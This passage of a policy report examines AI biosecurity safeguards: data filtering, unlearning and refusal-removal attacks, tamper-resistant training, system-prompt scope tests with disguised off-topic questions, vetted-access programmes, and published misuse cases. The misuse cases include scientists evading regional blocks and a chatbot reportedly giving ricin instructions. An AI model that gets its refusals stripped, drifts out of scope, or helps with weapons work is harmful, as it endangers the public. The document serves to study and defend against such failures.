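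With the small classifier alone, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25% and the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The drop is larger than the margin of error, but the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Anthropic did not test whether retraining would restore the hazardous knowledge.

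OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss-120b seems to have done even less. The company reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. Casper and colleagues judge this filtering ineffective. They conclude that removing text on an entire scientific field can create a lasting safeguard, but removing a niche topic usually doesn't. The results fit that conclusion. O'Brien's team removed nearly a tenth of all documents, including much harmless biology, while a filter that removes only the worst material leaves the surrounding science, from which a capable model can work out a good deal.

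More precise comparisons are difficult because companies rarely disclose how much training data they removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the idea for the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

Filtering training data by token may preserve more scientific knowledge than filtering whole documents. A document filter has to discard a long review article because of one dangerous paragraph, while a token filter can remove the paragraph and keep the rest. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford tested this on medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering beat document filtering, and in models of 1.8 billion parameters it slowed learning of the unwanted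 subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. It also preserved ability in related fields. These models are far smaller than any that would worry a biosecurity expert.

### When the user supplies the text

A model that lacks knowledge because its training data was filtered can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Someone with a filtered model could therefore get help by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine.

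The researchers reply that a person who can find the text can also read it without a model, so the extra help is limited. This is right about facts but less convincing about troubleshooting, because a beginner may have the right paper and still not understand why the experiment failed. A model trained without any virology text should be worse at troubleshooting than one trained with it, but the *Deep Ignorance* tests used short questions and did not measure this.

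The same gap could be useful for a hosted model. A provider could train a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only when a vetted scientist is using it. An outsider who got past the refusals would then get much less sensitive information from the model.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Most existing models were trained without strict filtering, and retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. *Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, while *tamper-resistant training* tries to make a model's protections survive later changes. Both are difficult because further training after the main phase seems to change a model only superficially. The knowledge remains, and a little more training can recover it.

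*Circuit breaking* is one of the stronger methods. It trains the model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when the subject is hazardous but stays the same when the subject is harmless. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it was about as effective as filtering at keeping models from answering hazardous questions, and it worked even when the user supplied the abstract. Retraining quickly undid it, however. Filtering resists retraining but not supplied text, and models with both defences did best overall. No defence held against the two kinds of attack combined.

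The same team also tried to teach its models false biology, reasoning that false knowledge might be harder to correct than missing knowledge is to fill in. Training on the invented documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on making refusals harder to remove. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are already on public websites, and the usual tools for making them need no retraining and little skill. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a way to edit a model before release so that these tools damage a harmless decoy and leave the refusals in place. The edit takes about two minutes on one chip. In tests on one version of Llama 3, it cut the share of harmful requests answered after the standard attack from 85% to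 1.8%, and after an attack with an automated tool from 88.7% to 18%.

An attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it still succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best of the older, more resource-intensive defences. Muhamed and colleagues also excluded attackers who retrain the model. Their method would stop people who download a popular tool and run it once, but not a group prepared to spend a week on the problem. Most people who remove a model's refusals are probably in the first group.

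Attacking these defences also requires less and less skill. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an AI agent able to do machine-learning engineering can do the attacker's work, so tamper resistance depends mainly on how much computing the attacker has to pay for. Guerra, who led the RAND study, calls tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but says it is unclear whether anyone will achieve them.

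### Design models trained without viral genomes

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers have relied on leaving out data more than chatbot companies have. Evo 2, an open genome model, was trained without data from viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences unique to viruses and those on the US government's list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

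In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether the data exclusion in Evo 2 would hold. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter version on the publicly available genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect people. As a control, they retrained another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. The first test measured how well each model predicted the genomes of 12 viruses it had not seen, using *perplexity*, a score that falls as predictions improve. The second measured how well each model identified mutations that would help the virus that causes COVID-19, also new to the models, escape immunity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

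| Version | Perplexity on unseen viruses | Score on the mutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released | 3.83 | No better than guessing |
| Retrained on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | No better than guessing |
| Retrained on viruses of people | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| A specialised tool built for this task | Not tested | 0.80 |

The exclusion worked on the released model, which could do neither task well. Retraining recovered part of the ability, but the gain over the control copy on unseen viruses was not statistically significant. The retrained model was still much worse than an existing specialised tool, so an attacker would have gained nothing on this task by tampering with Evo 2.

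That is only modestly reassuring, because Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could take in at once, which may have weakened its performance, and they tested its predictions but not the sequences it could write. They also note that an attacker can tolerate failures that a drug developer cannot. A model that usually produces useless designs could still be dangerous if it occasionally produced a working one.

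Excluding data from training is probably a weaker barrier for genome models than for chatbots. Many viral genomes are in public databases, already in the form a genome model needs, whereas O'Brien and colleagues hoped that good training text would be hard for an attacker to collect. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also question how well exclusion works against someone prepared to retrain a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that exclusion slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and warns that general-purpose AI systems can now help people undo it.

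*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, describes a form of *weight locking* for genome models. It alters the parameters so that standard retraining methods recover less of the restricted virology, while the model behaves as before for everyone else. Giving the complete model only to vetted researchers and publishing a reduced one is more dependable, but it gives up some of the openness that makes these models useful to science.

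### What developers of open-weight models do now

Few leading developers appear to filter their training data specifically for weapons content. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from Beam's training data, and says it will add filters for individual harms in future. OpenAI went further by reusing its CBRN filters for gpt-oss-120b, regardless of how well they worked.

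Most downloadable models rely on refusal training, and often not much of it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 open and closed models in which the most cautious refused almost every dangerous biology request, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. When Reflection ran the same benchmark with its own graders, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, so a developer can train a model to be much more cautious with little effect on ordinary users.

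The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind the leading closed models on such tasks.

Reflection justified Beam's release by its *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already download. It rated that risk as limited for both biological and chemical weapons. Part of the evidence was a trial in which 20 people without a scientific background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but most of the gap came from one Kimi user who scored 56.

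The low scores suggest that neither model helps complete beginners much. But the trial had no group working without a model, so it did not measure how much either one adds, and groups of ten are too small to detect help that reaches only one user in twenty. The participants also had no training in science, whereas a person able to strip a model's safeguards is likely to have some technical skill. For chemical weapons, Reflection relied mainly on a multiple-choice test and an outside evaluation. Its four risk categories do not include radiological or nuclear weapons, even though radiological planning was the only field in which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift.

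The marginal-risk argument is partly sound. Withholding Beam would achieve little while people can download GLM-5.2, which did better than Beam on the virology test. The argument's weakness is that its baseline is updated with each release, so Beam is now part of the baseline for the next model.

Open weights also have benefits. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies argued that defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face had used open models to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on closed models wrongly classified its investigators as attackers.

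*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that government bodies regard restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Casper and colleagues favour releasing in stages, which falls between a ban and immediate release. A developer could host a new model for several months, retrain it as an attacker would and run trials with people who have some training, then decide whether to publish the weights. Anyone who wanted to run or adapt the model themselves would have to wait, but the developer could still tighten the safeguards or keep the model hosted if the results were bad.

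## Enforcing a declared purpose in software

A company that hosts its model can use software to enforce a purpose declared in a contract. It can build an application that handles one task and declines everything else, or it can loosen the filters for users whose purpose it has checked. The first method depends on the model's judgement of which requests are on-topic, and the second on the company's judgement of whom to trust.

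### Keeping an application to one task

Most business chatbots run on a general model that could discuss almost anything. The easiest way to narrow one is with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In it, the deployer describes the assistant's job, the subjects it may discuss and how it should decline other requests. The model's replies depend on the user's messages as well as these instructions, so a user can sometimes get it to depart from them.

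A deployer can add a *topic filter*, a separate program that checks whether a question is within the application's declared purpose. It works like the weapons classifiers, but it identifies permitted topics rather than dangerous ones. The laboratory-supply company could therefore build one from its catalogue without knowing which questions about toxic agents are dangerous.

The deployer can also restrict *tools*, the databases, programs and websites that the assistant can reach. Ordinary access rules enforce this, so users cannot prompt an assistant into searching the web if it has no search tool. The model still keeps everything it learned in training, so restricting tools works best against misuse that needs outside resources, such as protein-design software or an ordering system.

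### How often models stay in scope

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well system prompts work on their own, using prompts written for 21 assistants, including a human-resources helper, a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, gave examples and warned the model about attempts to override it. Many deployers probably write less careful prompts.

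Each assistant then received 50 questions that belonged to its job, 3,351 plainly unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded to look relevant. All the questions were harmless, so the models' training to refuse dangerous requests did not affect the results. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. The table shows a selection of the English results.

| Model | Relevant questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall score |
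|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 80 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |

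The overall score is the harmonic mean of the answer rate *A* and the average refusal rate *R*:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of the share of relevant questions answered and the share of off-topic questions refused, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything or by answering everything. Llama-3.3 answered 99.6% of the relevant questions but refused only 37.0% of the off-topic ones on average, which gives a score of about 54.

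Most of the models could recognise an undisguised off-topic question, but few could recognise a disguised one. The results of the two best models show that instructions alone can work well against this kind of test. However, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered an out-of-scope coding question after the researchers reworked it further, so a determined user may still get past a model with a high score.

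A company cannot assume that a better model will stay in scope. Qwen-3 32B refused 97% of plain off-topic questions without reasoning and 38% when it reasoned first. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more chances to produce a justification for answering. But reasoning raised the refusal rate of the 30B model in the same family from 82% to more than 99%, so that explanation is at best incomplete.

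Adding a short reminder after each user message, telling the model to go back to its instructions, raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still answered 98.3% of relevant ones. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised questions from 37.3% to 93.8%, but reduced the share of relevant questions it answered from 96.7% to 56.6%.

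Models also refused far fewer disguised questions after accepting one. When the researchers let a model in the human-resources helper role accept one such question and then continued the conversation, Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%, and Mistral's fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. A separate filter on the answers could catch the first mistake and end the conversation, which the models evidently do not do themselves.

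Llama-3.3 also scored 68.9% as a human-resources helper but averaged only 4.2% over all 21 roles. A deployer therefore learns little from a published average and should test its own assistant with its own instructions. The closed models in the table are more than a year old, and such findings of failure tend to go out of date.

### When a narrow scope helps against weapons

Keeping an assistant within its declared scope protects against weapons misuse only if dangerous questions fall outside that scope. For a human-resources assistant, they all do, and refusing them doesn't deprive employees of help they need, because no employee needs HR software to explain how to grow a virus. The same is true of bank assistants and airline chatbots. A company running one of these can reasonably treat a strict scope as the main safeguard it adds to whatever the model's provider has built in.

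Enforcing the declared purpose gives the vaccine assistant from the first section almost no protection, because the assistant is meant to answer questions about things like a failing virus culture, and its instructions tell the model to help. The laboratory-supply chatbot gets some protection. A topic filter would turn away someone asking how to spread a toxic agent, but it would allow questions about which reagents are compatible, or how to store them, as ordinary customer service. A deployer whose subject is chemistry or biology still needs a weapons classifier, and probably some check on who its customers are.

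### Usage policies and what happens to people who break them

Providers' usage policies apply to everyone on a hosted service, including people who reach the model through another company's application. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its services to develop, procure or use weapons, including CBRN weapons and explosives. Anthropic's more detailed policy of September 2025 forbids making CBRN weapons or their precursors, altering them to escape detection or medical treatment, designing ways to deliver them, and bypassing controls on buying the materials.

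Both policies define the offence by what the user is trying to do, so classifiers and reviewers have to determine the user's purpose before the company can act.

*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) lists Anthropic's responses to suspicious biological research on its service. The company banned accounts, blocked regional networks that users had hidden behind, and passed its findings to governments and other AI companies. It also restricted some suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Restricting accounts in this way suits doubtful cases because it reduces the help a user gets without requiring the company to prove bad intent. Anthropic did not publicly name the scientists or institutions, out of concern for legitimate research, so other providers depend on its private warnings.

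Academic and nonprofit researchers who receive free credits from Anthropic must still follow its usage policy, and the program's rules also require a biosecurity assessment of each application.

### Who gets the looser filters

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models, while GPT‑Rosalind, its most capable model for biology, has the separate application process described earlier. Applicants for trusted access must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission, so OpenAI can check one against the other.

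The organisation can then use the programme only for the research described in its approved application. That can include drug and vaccine development, public health, diagnostics, computational biology and supervised teaching. It also makes promises about its own staff:

- It has policies on misconduct and ways to report it.
- It has basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate.
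- A named person watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.
- It will tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse, unauthorised access or a breach of the terms.

False information on the form is a material breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, demand more documents or go to court, and most customers must cover third-party claims arising from use outside the terms. These terms have far more force than a licence on a downloaded model.

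OpenAI's help page *Life science research special access program* describes a limited scheme for selected institutions with service agreements. Approved users may get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but a narrower filter still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Ordinary users of Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still cannot use it for most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offers scientists credits for generally available models, and projects likely to set off the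 biology classifiers may qualify for exemptions.

Google DeepMind has used a simpler access restriction for its protein model AlphaFold 3. When it published the code in November 2024, it gave the parameters only to academic researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use. These conditions exclude drug companies but do little to screen out dishonest researchers. Google DeepMind also cannot see what researchers do with the parameters once they have them.

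### Measuring the difference between tiers

No developer appears to have published how often its biology filters block approved scientists compared with everyone else. Anthropic has published such a comparison for cybersecurity, another dual-use field, where its general models block most work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that the company introduced in October 2026. *Defense Access* is for people who investigate incidents and find weaknesses in their own systems, and *Red Team Access* adds authorised mock attacks. A third level, for organisations allowed to test systems such as power grids, has the fewest blocks.

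Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
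| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The software's restrictions closely matched the approved purpose. Staff approved to investigate incidents have little need to run a whole attack, and the filters blocked attempts to do so 92% of the time. The four attempts that succeeded may not matter much, since they could all have come from one easy challenge.

The test assumed that each account belonged to the right person. Anyone who obtained Red Team Access by deception would have achieved the same 34 successes as an honest tester. The figures therefore show that the control grants the right amount of access, but not who obtains it.

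A developer could easily produce the same table for biology. Wintermute's routine research tasks, 40% of which GPT-5.5's filter blocked, would be a good starting point. The developer could run them through an ordinary account and an approved one and publish the block rate for each.

### The case for managed access

Without managed access, a developer has to give a virologist and a stranger the same answer. Biology blocks fell by about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, on top of the 85% cut in August, so filters are now less of a nuisance for most people. If the two cuts can be combined, about 9% of the original blocks remain, though Anthropic measured the cuts on different versions of the model. The remaining blocks mostly affect professional biologists, the group that further tuning is least likely to help, and approving them individually would help them.

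A vetting programme can also speed up defensive work. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that people who prevent and respond to biological threats should get an advantage from frontier AI. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model for work such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and countermeasures.

In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026), an anonymous biologist accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence of its models' biological ability, and warned that these claims would invite heavy-handed regulation. The essay also complained that Fable 5's guardrails blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework at launch. Anthropic has since fixed much of that. The models' scores on virology troubleshooting have weakened the complaint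 about evidence, but the evidence outsiders can check about Mythos is still poor. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) warns that limiting access to a model may also limit how much outsiders know about what it can do.

### Laboratories that do not fit the form

Access programmes that verify a user's institution favour people who belong to one. A scientist between jobs, a community laboratory or a two-person start-up may do legitimate work but have little institutional proof to offer OpenAI. When a researcher complained in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the replies pointed to the trusted access form. That form is for organisations, so the advice helps a researcher at a university more than one working alone.

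Scientists outside the United States have had more difficulty getting access to Anthropic's best models. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain vetted US organisations, with wider access planned, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In June, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, but the episode shows that a company made to enforce a condition it has never checked can end up blocking users who meet it.

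Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world in August (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). These cover the company's general models, but subscribers still need separate approval to use Mythos, its best biology model.

Exclusion also weakens security, because a laboratory that cannot get approval can download an open-weight model that refuses little and use it unobserved. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) tries to balance security against fair access by matching checks to the tool's risk and the type of access requested. Someone who only sends queries to a hosted tool would face lighter checks than someone who wants a copy of the tool. NTI argues that hosted access with proper oversight can make a tool available to more people, and it leaves the operator with a record of how they use it.

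RAND's 2026 proposal for managed access platforms takes a similar approach. A platform would be only one layer of RAND's wider plan, so it would not have to catch every malicious user. That is a sensible basis for setting entry requirements. If DNA suppliers also check their customers, a platform can admit a small laboratory with an unusual structure and monitor its account more closely at first.

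### Insiders, stolen accounts and changed plans

Vetting is weakest against a real scientist with a hidden aim. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before trial. Someone in his position would have passed every check of identity, employer and purpose. The suspicious users Anthropic reported in September also included working scientists.

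Suppose a developer approves 1,000 organisations with 20 users each, and that one person in 10,000 would misuse the access. These figures are only illustrative. The developer should expect two such people among its 20,000 users, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

So a large programme should assume it has admitted someone it should not have. If thieves also stole 0.5% of the accounts each year, that would be 100 accounts, fifty times the number of dishonest insiders. Most of the thieves would have no interest in weapons, but the developer would have to find the few who did.

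OpenAI mostly leaves enforcement to the customer, through its requirements for a named overseer, access reviews and 24-hour notice. A large drug company already has a security department that does this work. At a small laboratory, the overseer may be the director, who could also be the person misusing the account. The duty to report within 24 hours also starts only when somebody suspects a problem.

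A customer's purpose can change without any dishonesty. A team approved for work on diagnostics might hire a new member, win a grant and start altering the virus it used to detect. OpenAI requires customers to report material changes to the information on their form, but the team may not see its new project as a change. The approval covers the organisation, and a scientist with looser filters can ask any biology question that the narrower filter lets through.

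Developers could narrow this gap by giving each approved project its own settings, so that the diagnostics team gets looser filters only for the pathogens it named. They could also make approval expire after a year. Both would take honest scientists some time. Restricting by project seems worth that time for the most dangerous pathogens, because anyone who steals or misuses an account has to stay close to its owner's normal work or set off an alarm.

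The developer has to keep conversations to notice any of this. Anthropic normally requires participants in its cyber programme to let it retain data for monitoring. It made a temporary exception for organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention, until a system that stores the records on the customer's side is ready. The organisations with the greatest need for secrecy may therefore have had both the loosest filters and the fewest records. If a developer makes the same exception for biology, it loses its best chance of catching an insider.

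### Numbers nobody has published

The developers' public pages describe the entry requirements in detail but include little about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how many organisations applied to their biology programmes, how many they rejected, how the rejections divide by country and size of laboratory, or how often approved users strayed from their stated purpose. The complaint that small and foreign laboratories lose out is plausible, but without the rejection figures it remains unmeasured.

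Scientific benefit is just as hard to judge. When GPT‑Rosalind launched in April, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had completed the last phase of clinical trials, and few had entered trials. A programme a few months old could not have changed that. Better early measures would be how many requests from approved scientists the model still refuses, and how long their projects take compared with those of similar scientists on the waiting list.

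The most important missing number is the share of bad applicants who are approved. Developers pay outsiders to attack their classifiers and could also pay them to attack their application process. A government partner could submit 50 invented applications, some from shell companies and some from real laboratories with a false project, and count the approvals. If the reviewers approved none of the 50, the true rate of wrongful approval would probably be below about 6%. The test would cost far less than a laboratory trial, and a developer could repeat it every year.

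## What misuse reports from deployed systems show

Without tests of that kind, most of the evidence on how well the controls work with real users comes from companies that detect misuse and publish the case. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology chapter describes five research projects that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no other company, in AI or elsewhere, that had published such evidence about its own platform.

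Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample. It described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

### Five research projects

The table shows what the researchers said they were doing and how much help they got.

| Project | Declared purpose and affiliation | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry | A grant application that presented the researchers as civilians and placed the work at a military institute | Nothing on the application. Later, editing of the project's written results |
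| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Research in a credible institutional setting | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, from Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how viruses in the smallpox family disable immune defences | A grant application for a state-associated laboratory, focused on weakening the virus | A complete draft in about an hour, from Claude Opus 5 |
| Cataloguing venom toxins and designing new ones | Painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, in a state-supported programme | Help building the catalogue and the design software |
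| Redesigning several toxins | Mostly medical aims, in a national research programme | Help with the research and with quarterly progress reports |

The controls contributed very unevenly to catching or limiting these projects.

| Control | What it did |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anthropic does not cite it as the reason for any of the five bans |
| Regional restriction | Failed to keep the researchers out, but later gave Anthropic its stated reason for the bans in the two toxin cases |
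| Classifier | Blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu work on weaker models, but let most of the other three projects through |
| Account review | Connected individual requests to institutions, state programmes and networks of accounts |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic staff still investigated because of the combination of the research and the military institute. They found a platform through which dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, were using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator regained access within days.

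In this case the classifier was more useful for detecting misuse than for preventing it. It led Anthropic to a whole network, but it did not stop the research, and some questions that Claude would have refused went to another company's more permissive model.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work, so all the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which cannot do expert-level biology. Leong's article attributed this to Anthropic restricting suspicious accounts, but Anthropic attributes it to the classifiers. The company judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

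That protection will probably weaken. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, and the weakest available model tends to improve with each generation. To keep the same protection, Anthropic will eventually have to put the stricter classifiers on its small models too.

Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it let through most of the toxin work, which involved trained scientists and new compounds. It also allowed the smallpox-family application, because the applicant explicitly wanted to weaken the virus. Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Anthropic diverts ordinary users' biology questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5, so even the fallback model can do a lot of an expert's desk work.

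Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. That rule is much easier to apply than a ban on weapons work, because the company only has to find out where the user is. But it would not have applied to the same researcher in a supported country, where Anthropic would have had to decide what the toxins were for.

### Why Anthropic could not settle the purpose

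A study of how a virus disables the immune system can help someone weaken the virus, but it can also help someone preserve or strengthen that ability. The scientists may not know which purpose the work serves. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that users do not announce a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way" (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

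The same publication also covers conventional weapons, where Anthropic had less trouble determining intended use. A group in Yemen used Claude to write software that was clearly for guiding a rocket, then test-fired one, apparently without success.

In the biology cases, investigators had to rely on circumstantial signs. Hidden identities are weak evidence, because anyone in an unsupported region, including a cancer researcher, has to hide their location to use Claude. The military institute is stronger evidence, though armies also develop vaccines. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. That is suspicious, but a scientist might do the same to protect unpublished work or follow secrecy rules. Together, the signs justified an investigation but did not show what the research was for. Klein acknowledged that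 Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

Anthropic responded by restricting more research, regardless of its purpose. Its tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer say this of its current models. It therefore launched Fable 5 with broad limits on biology.

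Anthropic goes further and concludes that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for vetted users, backed by stored records. The cases partly support this, since they show that account information reveals facts a classifier cannot detect, such as a military employer. But the scientists in the toxin cases worked in state-supported programmes and had plausible medical aims, so a programme that checked only identity, employer and purpose might have admitted them. The decision would probably have depended on their location.

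### Thirty-five research efforts in a month

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many.

News coverage was less cautious. KEYT, a California television station, described all 35 or so as involving potentially concerning activity. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic had not claimed.

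Even at the institutions that worried Anthropic most, the typical project the search found was harmless, so a blanket ban on their users would mostly stop ordinary science. The search is poor evidence of how many dangerous projects there were, because it covered only activity that Anthropic could link to an institution, so it would have missed researchers who hid their affiliation well.

Anthropic takes its cases as a sign that state-linked scientists doing sensitive research want American models and routinely get around the rules to use them, and the evidence supports this conclusion. Anthropic does not take the cases as a sign that Claude is currently bringing a biological attack closer.

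### What is known about OpenAI and Google

The main evidence about ChatGPT comes from the press. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked it how to make poisons and biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities.

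These users seem very different from Anthropic's scientists. One user who received detailed instructions for making the poison ricin also said something about killing their parents, according to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the story. If that is accurate, neither a vague request nor a respectable cover story explains the failure. The user may have been joking or testing the system, but OpenAI could not have known that from the conversation alone.

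The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. On this account, the documented assessment became more reassuring as the evidence from real use got worse. The article relies largely on unnamed employees, and OpenAI replied that it trains its models to decline harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information.

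OpenAI publishes its investigations of other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts the company banned for promoting a fake think tank, and its *Security* page lists a September post on a campaign to copy its models. An equally detailed report on the poison and weapons questions would let outsiders check the Journal's story.

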